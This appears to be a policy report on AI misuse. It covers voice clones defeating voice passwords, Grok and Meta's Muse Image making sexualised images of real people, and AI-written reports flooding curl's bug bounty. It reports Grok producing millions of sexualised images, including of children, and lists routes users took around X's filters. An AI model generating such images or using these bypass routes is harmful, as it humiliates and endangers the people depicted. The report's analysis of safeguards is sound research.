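A voice password does not detect clones by itself, because it checks only whether two voices match. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested forensic examiners, who compare voices for courts, on both tasks. They usually recognised clones from a 2022 open-source system but found ElevenLabs' 2024 clones harder to recognise. Modern clones could also score as well as genuine recordings on the examiners' measure of whether the same person was speaking. A good clone is made to match the real voice, so a more accurate matching system would not necessarily stop it.

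Dedicated detectors look for traces of the generating software instead. Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. An equal error rate of 13% means 87% recall and a 13% false positive rate. The table uses results from *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025). The last column is calculated on the assumption that one call in 1,000 uses a clone.

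| Detector | Test recordings | Equal error rate | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-AASIST | Standard benchmark | 0.82% | about 11% |
| XLSR-AASIST | Compressed speech | 2.85% | about 3% |
| XLSR-SLS | Chinese speech | 13.06% | about 0.7% |
| AASIST | Chinese speech | 49.11% | about 0.1% |

Low precision is tolerable if a flagged caller only has to answer another question. The larger problem is that performance falls quickly on unfamiliar material. The last detector in the table did barely better than guessing on Chinese speech.

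Other studies found similar failures. *TwinShift* (Hong, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors struggled when both the generator and the speaker were new to them. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) tested detectors on another unfamiliar generator. One flagged nearly all the genuine speech as fake, while another missed many of the fakes. Retraining on the new generator helped, but often made a detector worse at recognising fakes from other generators.

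Detectors can also mistake unfamiliar genuine recordings for fakes. One detector in a 2026 competition flagged none of the genuine recordings that the organisers had made public, but 11.25% of genuine recordings it had not seen, according to *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). A bank that tuned its detector on its own archive could see a similar rise in false alarms when customers changed phones.

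*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a detector's developer, reports the most encouraging result for phone lines. Its detector reliably recognises fully synthetic speech, even over a telephone connection. But recall falls by about 40 percentage points when someone plays the clone through a loudspeaker and records it with a microphone. A fraudster could do much the same by holding a phone up to a laptop. If the detector caught 95% of clones sent directly, it would catch only about 55% of re-recorded ones.

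None of these studies measured recall on fraudulent calls to a bank. The closest evidence comes from deepfakes circulated in 2024, mostly on social media. By a standard measure, audio detectors performed about 50% worse on these than on earlier benchmarks, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). The paper adds that most detectors analyse a complete recording, whereas a bank has to decide while the caller is still talking.

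Detectors are useful as an extra warning, but a bank cannot safely assume that high recall in a test will last. The protection from retiring the voice password doesn't depend on recall, so the bank no longer has to keep up with each new generator or with attackers who can try several until one gets through.

### Who bears the cost?

#### People who have lost their speech

Withholding a voice generator is hardest on people who need a synthetic voice to talk. In OpenAI's trial of Voice Engine, doctors at Lifespan, a Rhode Island health system, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project. Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities, used Voice Engine to give non-verbal people voices that sounded less robotic and stayed the same across languages.

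Consent checks can also exclude people who have lost their speech. OpenAI's current rules require the speaker to read a sentence aloud, and the request fails if they depart from the script. Someone who can no longer speak may have old recordings but can't read the sentence aloud. They could use a voice made from a written description, but it won't be the voice their family remembers. A provider could reduce this harm by letting a hospital confirm the patient's identity and consent.

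Detection also has a drawback for people who speak through a device. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) explicitly leaves aside legitimate synthetic speech, such as the output of a device that speaks for someone who cannot. Even a perfect detector would flag that person on every call, because it detects synthetic speech, not misuse. A phone line that accepted voice passwords and blocked synthetic speech would shut out some of the callers with the fewest alternatives.

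#### Callers who struggle with other checks

For most callers, losing a voice password would be a small inconvenience. In 2015 New Zealand's revenue minister said that voice identification saved each caller about 40 seconds, or 15,000 hours a year across all callers, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand tax department's voice identification feature enrolls 1.4M users*. This implies about 1.35 million calls a year. If callers valued their time at $20 an hour, an invented figure, retiring voice passwords would cost them $300,000 a year, or about 22 cents a call. Extra staff time would add to that cost, but preventing a few large thefts could cover it.

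Some people find the other methods hard, which the average doesn't show. *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026), from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes an older woman who failed her bank's questions over the phone and lost access to online banking. She said the first question would have been difficult for anyone and that the experience made her feel like a scammer. In another case, the ombudsman did not uphold a couple's complaint that mandatory checks in a banking app discriminated against older customers. Neither case involved a retired voice password, but both show what a customer might face without one.

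Voice passwords exclude people too. HMRC's system works only in English and only for adults, and some disabled callers cannot create a voiceprint. These callers answer security questions instead, so HMRC could retire the voice password without building a new fallback. It would have to make the existing fallback easier for people who forget their answers, for instance by letting them arrange a call back to a number already on file.

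Calling back on a known number also protects people whom banks can't protect by changing their login systems. Seth advises anyone who gets an urgent request in a familiar voice to hang up and call the person on a saved number. Like Singapore's ban on links in bank texts, this replaces a difficult judgement about what is genuine with a simple rule. It works whichever voice generator the scammer used, as long as a frightened parent remembers to do it.

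## Image editing of real people: Grok and Muse Image

A bank can stop accepting voices as passwords, but people whose photos are online cannot stop others from recognising their faces, so they depend on the companies that run image tools. In January 2026, X restricted its chatbot Grok after users used it to sexualise photos of women and children. X relied mostly on filters, which missed a great deal. In July, Meta took three days to withdraw a feature that let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into AI images. Both companies left other ways to make such pictures, and dedicated undressing apps were also available.

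### Making and publishing in one request

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X, the social network. People can use Grok privately, through its app and website, or tag its account in a public conversation on X. In late December 2025, X added a feature that altered real photos. Someone could reply to a woman's holiday picture, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and see the result in the same conversation.

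Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, compare this with the older way of making such images, in which an abuser had to find a suitable tool, obtain and upload a photo of the victim, generate the image in private, and then publish it elsewhere. On X, the tool and often the photo were already there, and generating the image also published it. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, add that a woman targeted in replies to her own posts got a notification for each new image.

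Use of the feature rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

### Three million sexualised images

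The best-known estimate of the abuse comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, and that 101 of these appeared to show children. Scaled up, that makes about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. The first figure is quite precise because the sample is large, but the second is based on only 101 images and could reasonably be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

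CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not look at the original photos or the users' requests. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH therefore could not tell whether an image was an edited photo, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented. The 3 million include some pictures that harmed nobody, such as bikini pictures that people requested of themselves.

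Other researchers used different definitions and got different shares. The New York Times had AI models check 525,000 images for sexualised women. AI Forensics, a French non-profit, looked for people in "minimal attire". Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images over 24 hours.

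| Who counted | What they counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Genevieve Oh | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

Even the lowest share amounts to 1.8 million images in nine days. Oh counted about 6,700 an hour on X, while five leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour over the same period.

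### What X restricted

X made several changes in two weeks, and at least three governments blocked Grok altogether.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | X removes illegal images and suspends accounts | Detection |
| 9 January | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users | Partial removal |
| From 10 January | Indonesia, Malaysia and later the Philippines block Grok | Removal, by governments |
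| 14 January | X blocks revealing edits of real people through Grok's account | Detection |
| 14 January | X blocks images of real people in bikinis or underwear where they are illegal | Partial removal by country, which relies on detection |

X first relied on punishing users. It warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who uploaded it, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). This left the tool available, and each image caused harm before anyone reviewed it. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children that CCDH had identified were still on X.

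Conger and colleagues report that restricting the feature to paying users greatly reduced the number of images. X argued that the restriction also made abusers easier to identify, much as Craigslist had argued for its card fee. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people could easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said many of the accounts that targeted her already belonged to verified users. The British government called the change insulting to victims because it made creating unlawful images a premium service.

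The limit also had large gaps. According to TechSpot, it stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for users without a subscription.

The 14 January block was in practice a form of detection, even though it applied to everyone, including subscribers. Software had to decide, request by request, whether a photo showed a real person and whether the new clothes were revealing. Like most filters, it missed some cases. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

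Reporters quickly found other routes. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) confirmed on 15 January that free users could still edit pictures with X's "Edit image" button and on Grok's website and app. A free account in California could still make images of people in bikinis. Matthews (2026) reported that a researcher at AI Forensics said Grok's website would still produce photorealistic nudity.

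Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* identifies another problem with blocking by country. X checked the requester's location, but the harm falls on the person in the picture. Someone in a country without a block can make an image of a woman in Britain, and people in Britain can see it within minutes. A requester can also disguise their location with a VPN.

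#### A test with reporters' own photos

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and often said that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in late January. Its safeguards therefore blocked at most 18% of the prompts in the first round and 33% in the second. These are upper limits because Grok sometimes returned a generic error instead of a refusal. Reuters could not tell whether the improvement was real or due to chance.

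The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined every one. Grok's low recall therefore doesn't prove that detection must fail, because competitors already had filters that stopped these requests. But the test was easy, since many of the prompts openly mentioned the lack of consent, a detail a real abuser can leave out. The test also didn't measure how many legitimate edits the stricter chatbots refused.

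### What people still asked Grok for

Fontana and colleagues measured the abuse that continued on X after the January restrictions. X had refused their request for data, so they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations and found 51,477 in which Grok had generated an image. The images were still available for 50,041 of these.

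An AI model screened the conversations for cases where a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. It flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Excluding these cases, the share is 2.94%.

The abuse continued throughout the five weeks. Users asked for more revealing clothes in 60% of the confirmed cases and for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit, in 54%. Only 5% involved swimwear, the clothing that X had named in its announcement. Users may have learned to avoid the word "bikini", though nobody has comparable figures from before the block. Three-quarters of the cases combined two or more kinds of change, and many of these changes would look harmless alone. A filter that judged each instruction separately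 could miss their combined effect.

About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. The screening model classified nearly a quarter of targets as private individuals, but it assigned people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

#### Why the share did not fall from 65% to 3%

CCDH's 65% and this 3% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that X's restrictions had almost ended the abuse. CCDH counted images by how they looked, regardless of who had asked for them. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person. An AI-generated model in swimwear, or a bikini photo in which Grok had changed only the background, could count towards the 65% but not the 3%.

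The samples also differed. CCDH drew on everything Grok's account posted during a surge, while Fontana and colleagues could analyse only images still online weeks later. Users or X may have deleted some of the worst ones by then. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images had been abusive, the abusive share would have been 5.8%.

A share also doesn't measure the total number of images. If legitimate use of Grok had grown quickly, the share of abuse could have fallen while the number of victims stayed the same. Fontana and colleagues had no earlier sample collected in the same way, and say they cannot tell whether the abuse increased, decreased or stayed level.

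Abuse through Grok's public account probably fell a good deal after early January, though nobody has measured by how much. The number of images dropped after the feature was limited to paying users, and Reuters found that the account no longer produced sexualised pictures in such large numbers.

### A detector that was right 58% of the time

About 58% of the screening model's flags were correct (1,526 of 2,643). The model wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the non-abusive conversations (1,117 of 48,515), but abuse was so rare that these errors still made up about 42% of its flags. If half the conversations had been abusive, more than 95% of the same model's flags would have been correct.

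Recall is harder to judge. The researchers checked 200 conversations by hand, half of them flagged and half not, and found that the model had recognised more than 98% of the requests for sexualised images. But unflagged conversations outnumbered flagged ones by about 18 to one in the full set, so the same rate of misses among unflagged conversations would lower recall much more there than in the sample. If one in every 100 unflagged conversations was abusive, which would be compatible with the check, the model would have missed about 470 cases and its recall would be about 76%. The check was too small to rule out a much higher or lower figure.

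A precision of 58% would be tolerable if X only declined to post the flagged image, but a person should review the case before X closes an account.

#### Banning the repeat requesters

Of 19,998 people who asked Grok for an image, 839 had at least one confirmed case. Among them, 170 repeat requesters were responsible for 857 cases, or 56.2%, and the nine most active for 309. Banning those 170 people might have prevented more than half the abuse without restricting anyone else's tools.

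But the 56.2% includes each person's first case, which X would need to see before it could ban them. If X had caught every requester at their first case and kept them off for good, it would have prevented 687 cases (45%), and the other 839 would still have happened.

The table compares that policy with two others. It assumes that nobody gets around the measure and counts only the 1,526 confirmed cases, so it leaves out any abuse the screening model missed.

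| Policy | Confirmed cases prevented | Cost to honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Ban each user after a first confirmed case | 687 (45%) | Legitimate requests by 839 banned users |
| Block every image the model flags | 1,526 (100%) | 1,117 conversations |
| Stop Grok from posting any images publicly | 1,526 (100%) | About 48,500 conversations |

The table may understate what bans could do. The researchers saw only some of Grok's conversations, so a person with one case in the sample may have made many other requests. Paying users also lose money when X bans them. But bans would work less well if X missed first offences or if people came back with new accounts. Fontana and colleagues think targeted restrictions could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

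Blocking flagged images looks better than bans, because it can also protect the first victim. Comparing it with stopping public images altogether is harder. If the model really missed about 470 cases, removal would prevent those too, but it would also stop roughly 47,000 more legitimate conversations, or about 100 for each additional case prevented. Leaving aside displacement and running costs, removal would be better if a sexualised image did at least 100 times as much harm as an ordinary image did good.

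That threshold falls if honest users have good substitutes. They could make a picture in Grok's private app and post it themselves, which takes a little longer. If they kept 80% of the value that way, removal would be justified if a sexualised image did more than about 18 times as much harm as an ordinary image did good. Abusers could use the same route, and if that restored half the prevented harm, the threshold would be about 36. Many ordinary requests are for jokes or decorations, while a sexualised picture can humiliate a woman in front of everyone who reads her posts. So removing images from Grok's public replies would probably have been justified, at least until X had a filter with proven high recall.

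Such a removal can be temporary. Google disabled image generation in Gemini after it produced historically absurd pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, and restored the feature only after fixing the problem. DiResta and Szóka contrast this with X, which started charging for image generation instead of suspending it.

### Meta's three-day feature

Meta launched its Muse Image model on 7 July 2026. One feature let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into an AI picture by tagging the account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reports that Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, and that anyone who objected had to opt out.

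Meta said its tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. Those protections could not resolve the main complaint, which was that many people did not want strangers to use their faces even in harmless pictures. A detector can look for nudity, but an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Someone may welcome a picture of themselves at a party if a friend made it, but find the same picture disturbing if it came from a stranger.

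Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said only a clear opt-in would be acceptable. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, saying it had "missed the mark".

Meta withdrew less than many people thought. SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature* quotes a digital literacy consultant who said that Meta still let people "remix" other users' content unless those users opted out, and that it had not deleted pictures made with the withdrawn feature. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) still advertises tools for uploading, editing and combining photos. Someone who wants to generate a picture of a stranger can save a photo from a public account and upload it, so the removal mostly took away a shortcut.

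Even a shortcut can matter when it encourages people to do something they would not otherwise have thought of, as happened with Grok. But it is impossible to say how much harm the withdrawal prevented, because Meta did not reveal how many images people had made or how many accounts they had used, PPC Land notes.

Removing a feature usually disrupts honest users least soon after launch. This one was three days old, and removing it disrupted them little because nobody had built a business or a habit around it. Microsoft, by contrast, had faced complaints from companies that had relied on macros for years.

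Meta also offers a version based on consent. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* describes a "likeness" that people can create from their own photos in its AI apps. They can keep it to themselves or share it with followers they approve, followers they follow back, or everyone. Meta notifies them when someone uses it, and they can delete the result. This keeps most of the value for friends who want to make pictures together, but less for someone who wants to joke about a celebrity. It also doesn't prevent anyone from uploading a saved photo.

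### Where people can go instead

A determined abuser whom Grok or Meta refuses has plenty of alternatives, including services built for undressing people. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found links on Reddit to 54 commercial undressing apps. It also found 156 small add-on files on 4chan that adapt image models to depict particular people, covering 141 female celebrities.

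Most of Grok's users were probably less determined. The 14-fold jump in images after Musk's post suggests that many people joined in because the tool was in front of them and others were using it. If even a tenth of the 6,700 sexualised images an hour had moved to the five leading deepfake sites, those sites' combined output would have at least roughly doubled. Nobody has published a count that would show whether this happened. An undressing app also lacks Grok's instant audience, although people can post its output on X themselves. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

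#### Three forums after a new law

The best evidence on displacement comes from an earlier crackdown. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, closed after a service provider dropped it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied what happened on 4chan and two other forums, which it calls Websites A and B.

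The researchers compared the sections for fake or AI-generated sexual images with other pornographic sections on the same site. For each fake-image section, they weighted the other sections so that their combined activity closely matched its activity before the law passed. They used this weighted mix to estimate what the section's activity would have been without the law.

| Section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Did it stand out from other sections? |
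|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Yes, but with only nine others for comparison |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images of real people. Many of the targets were girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

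Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Activity on these three sites showed no sign of an overall fall, and the pattern resembles what happened after FOSTA, when sex advertising moved to new sites. But displacement from MrDeepfakes cannot explain most of the increase. That site collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or some 130 a week, whereas Website A alone gained 737 a week. Even if MrDeepfakes was several times busier than average when it closed, other causes must have contributed.

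Better image generators could explain the increase. They would have increased posting in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornographic ones, so their effect could look like the law's in the comparison. On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, before the House voted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British one whose deadline fell that month. The results are good evidence that the law and the closure did not quickly suppress this abuse, but weak evidence that they made it worse.

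The study also ended in September 2025, well before the May 2026 deadline for platforms to set up a process for removing reported images, one of the law's main provisions. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of takedowns on the forums, so the law had affected few people by the time the study ended.

### Laws against images and laws against tools

The Take It Down Act targets publication and hosting. DiResta and Szóka explain that it does not require Grok to stop people from uploading a photo to make altered versions, and does not ban possession of models trained on such images. A victim has to find an image and report it, and by then others have seen it. Many of Grok's pictures may also fall outside the law. Reuters said the law could cover images of full nudity or explicit sex acts, but its test produced no such images.

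Other authorities were using or extending existing laws in early 2026. Britain can prosecute people who create sexualised images without consent, and can fine companies under the Online Safety Act. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X, and Britain's government announced plans for further legislation. California ordered X and xAI to stop generating explicit images without consent, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI. India's rules from February 2026 require platforms to take down illegal synthetic media within three hours of notification. All of these measures except California's order mainly punish users, regulate platforms or speed up takedowns, and none of them is a general ban on undressing tools.

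Just Security argues for restricting what the tools can do, because a restriction works before anyone is hurt, whereas moderators who delete images one at a time have more work as people make more of them. It adds that a model's legitimate uses are a poor defence when the harm is foreseeable, severe and preventable by the company.

A ban is easy to justify for an app that exists only to undress people. San Francisco's city attorney has sued the developers of one such app under a law against unfair business practices. A ban is harder to write for general image editors. Software that can add a coat to a person in a photo can usually remove one too, so a law against sexualised edits would in effect require the company to detect them with high recall. DiResta and Szóka prefer safeguards to bans on image generation, and suggest independent audits of training data and legal protection for researchers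 who test whether models will produce child sexual abuse material.

### The edits honest users want

People edit photos of real people for many ordinary reasons. Meta's examples include restoring an old family photo, erasing a stranger from the background, trying a new hairstyle and turning a selfie into a postcard. None of these requires Grok or Muse Image to undress anyone, so a filter that worked perfectly would prevent very little legitimate use. The main exception would be people who want revealing pictures of themselves, who may have made the 57 first-person requests.

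Imperfect filters can also block legitimate edits. A cautious filter could refuse a swimmer who wants to brighten a competition photo, or a shop that wants to show its swimwear on a model who has agreed to it. These users can turn to conventional editing software, which takes more skill but doesn't screen edits by purpose.

Removing all editing of real people would be a much larger loss if every company did it. When only one company does, honest users can usually find a good replacement, such as another mainstream service that will restore a family photo. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's model all refused the Reuters prompts, so someone who wants to undress a colleague in a photo has to find a specialised app and perhaps pay for it, trusting it with their card details. This difference between honest users and abusers is unusual. When OpenAI withheld its voice generator, for example, fraudsters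 could buy an equally useful one from a respectable competitor.

X divided users less sensibly by limiting the public tool to those who paid. An abuser could keep it by subscribing, for about $8 a month in St. Clair's case, while someone who occasionally asked Grok for a harmless picture lost access.

The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines removed much more than image editing. Only about 2.5% of the public conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected contained an image made by Grok. Most people who tag Grok want information, a fact-check or help with an argument. If use was similar in those countries, about 39 of every 40 conversations that the blocks prevented would not have contained an image made by Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced the January restrictions.

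## Open submissions: bug bounties, preprints and grant applications

Software can screen a request to edit a photo, but a person usually has to judge a bug report, a scientific paper or a grant application. With AI, writing these submissions takes almost no effort, while judging one can still take hours. In response, the open-source project curl stopped paying for security reports in 2026 but still let anyone send one. Worthless reports had largely disappeared by spring, probably because AI tools had improved, and curl then had more good reports than it could comfortably handle. The preprint server arXiv, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the code-hosting site GitHub restricted the submissions themselves.

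A mistaken bug report takes up as much of a reviewer's time as a dishonest one, although it isn't strictly misuse because its author means no harm. The decision rule therefore works in much the same way if M counts both.

### What a report costs to read

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. A serious flaw could do enormous harm, so the seven members of its security team feel obliged to look at every report.

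Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report sent to curl in 2025 took three or four team members between 30 minutes and three hours apiece. Most of the team worked on curl part time, and some might have had only three hours a week for it.

The table assumes that each report takes 3.5 hours of reviewers' time in total. The volumes and shares of valid reports are rounded and roughly match curl's experience.

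| Period | Reports a week | Share that are valid | Reviewer hours a week | Reviewer hours per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5 | 15% | 5 | 23 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 5% | 12 | 70 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15% | 25 | 23 |

In 2025 the main problem was waste, since each real vulnerability took three times as much reviewing as before. By spring 2026 a valid report took no more reviewing than in 2024, but the team needed nearly five times as many hours a week. Removing bad reports would help much less with this larger workload than with the waste in 2025.

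### Why disclosure, bans and ridicule failed

curl began its bounty programme in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out $101,020, according to Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties* (2026), or about $1,160 for each.

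More than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. One report in May 2025 claimed to have found a flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a web protocol. It included test code and output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function it blamed did not exist, as Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

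He first added a required question to the submission form asking whether people had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Anyone who expected the answer to count against them had a reason to lie.

Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, and because there were so many reporters that removing one made hardly any difference. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but this matters little to someone who has just joined.

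curl could have listened only to people with a good record. But most reports come from people who have never sent the project anything before, Stenberg writes, and many use pseudonyms. A rule that favoured known names would have blocked a lot of honest newcomers along with the careless ones.

Stenberg also ridiculed bad reports in public, which he thought helped somewhat but not enough to stop them. Someone using a throwaway name has little to lose, and newcomers may not know that earlier reporters were ridiculed. The ridicule could also be cruel. One reporter complained that the exposure had ruined their professional life. Stenberg doubted this because he knew the reporter only by an alias, but he accepted that the person might be a teenager who had made a single mistake, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*.

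Several people suggested that curl charge a fee to submit a report and refund it if the report was valid. Stenberg rejected this because international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

### Taking away the money

That January, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. They brought the year's total to 20 in just over two weeks. Stenberg had already begun preparing to end the bounty, and curl stopped paying it on 31 January.

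curl had removed the financial incentive to report flaws, but anyone could still report one. If a report had a 1% chance of earning $1,000, it would be worth $10 on average. Few people would spend a day writing a report for that, but many might spend two minutes asking a chatbot to do it. Without the reward, a careless report earns nothing, but people who want to improve curl or make a name for themselves still have a reason to write. A cap on reports, like WhatsApp's cap on forwarding, would have obstructed these people too.

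Joshua Rogers, who had used AI to find many real bugs in open-source software, supported the decision. He told Elektroniktidningen that the real attraction of finding a flaw in curl was fame, and that $10,000 was not much for someone who could find a critical one. But he pointed out that a reward worth the price of lunch in Sweden could be a large sum to someone in a poorer place. Skilled researchers in poorer places therefore probably lost the most from the decision.

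There were already reasons to doubt that money was the main cause of the flood. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to comparable open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply. At a talk Stenberg gave at a conference in early 2026, an audience member described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never had a bounty.

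### Fewer reports, then more and better ones

The number of reports fell at first. On 12 February, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* thought it was too early to conclude anything and noted that some AI-written junk had already arrived. By 25 February he reported that the flow had "dried out substantially".

But when curl ended the bounty, it also left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws privately through GitHub, which might have discouraged some of them. GitHub's system could not publish rejected reports or let the team label them, and it emailed the full text of each report, which risked leaking secrets. Curl therefore returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

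The return in March was a rough test of whether the change of platform had kept bad reports away. If it had, bad reports should have come back. Reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024. He no longer considered AI-written junk a problem.

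The end of the bounty probably doesn't explain this improvement. When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg replied under his username, bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, and curl's decision could hardly have caused that. Ending the rewards may have reduced the number of reports in February, but by March AI tools had become much better at finding real flaws.

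The same timing makes it hard to tell what curl lost by ending payments. Confirmed vulnerabilities became more frequent afterwards, so the project did not run short of useful reports. But some skilled people may have left without anyone noticing, because others with good AI tools more than replaced them.

By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. For several days in October curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At 3.5 hours per report, a week at that rate would take 245 hours, or 35 hours per team member. The team can't have spent that long on each report, but Stenberg did spend most of a week sorting through them.

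### Why curl could not ban AI

Even in the worst months, a ban on AI would have deprived curl of many useful bug reports. In January 2026 Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Stenberg (2025) reported in *A new breed of analyzers* that a single list from Rogers had produced about 50 fixes. People had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities that were awaiting publication in December 2025, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

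By October 2026, a ban on AI-assisted reports would have stopped almost all reporting. Stenberg wrote that every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months involved AI to some extent. Some people still advised him to ignore them, but he replied that this would leave real vulnerabilities in place and curl's users exposed. Attackers can run the same tools and find the flaws that curl ignores.

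Better tools therefore changed both sides of the decision rule. Fewer reports were worthless and more were valuable, which weakened the case for closing the channel. But every report, good or bad, added to the review work. A detailed and mostly correct report can take longer to assess than obvious nonsense, because the team has to decide whether a real bug is also a security risk.

#### A month without reports

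curl did close the channel for a while. From 1 July to 3 August 2026 it accepted no vulnerability reports at all, a break it called the "summer of bliss". This was full removal, though temporary, and it affected careful and careless reporters equally.

The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to neglected features and documentation. Stenberg (2026) called the decision possibly the project's best in a long while. He recalled only one report, which went to his private address and which he ignored. No emergency occurred, and no company bought a support contract to keep its access to the team.

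The backlog he had feared did not appear either. In the first week after reopening, curl received seven reports, one of which described a real but minor vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. Perhaps many people who would have submitted reports in July did not submit them later. If so, the break saved the team a lot of reading, but some real flaws may have gone unreported for longer than a month.

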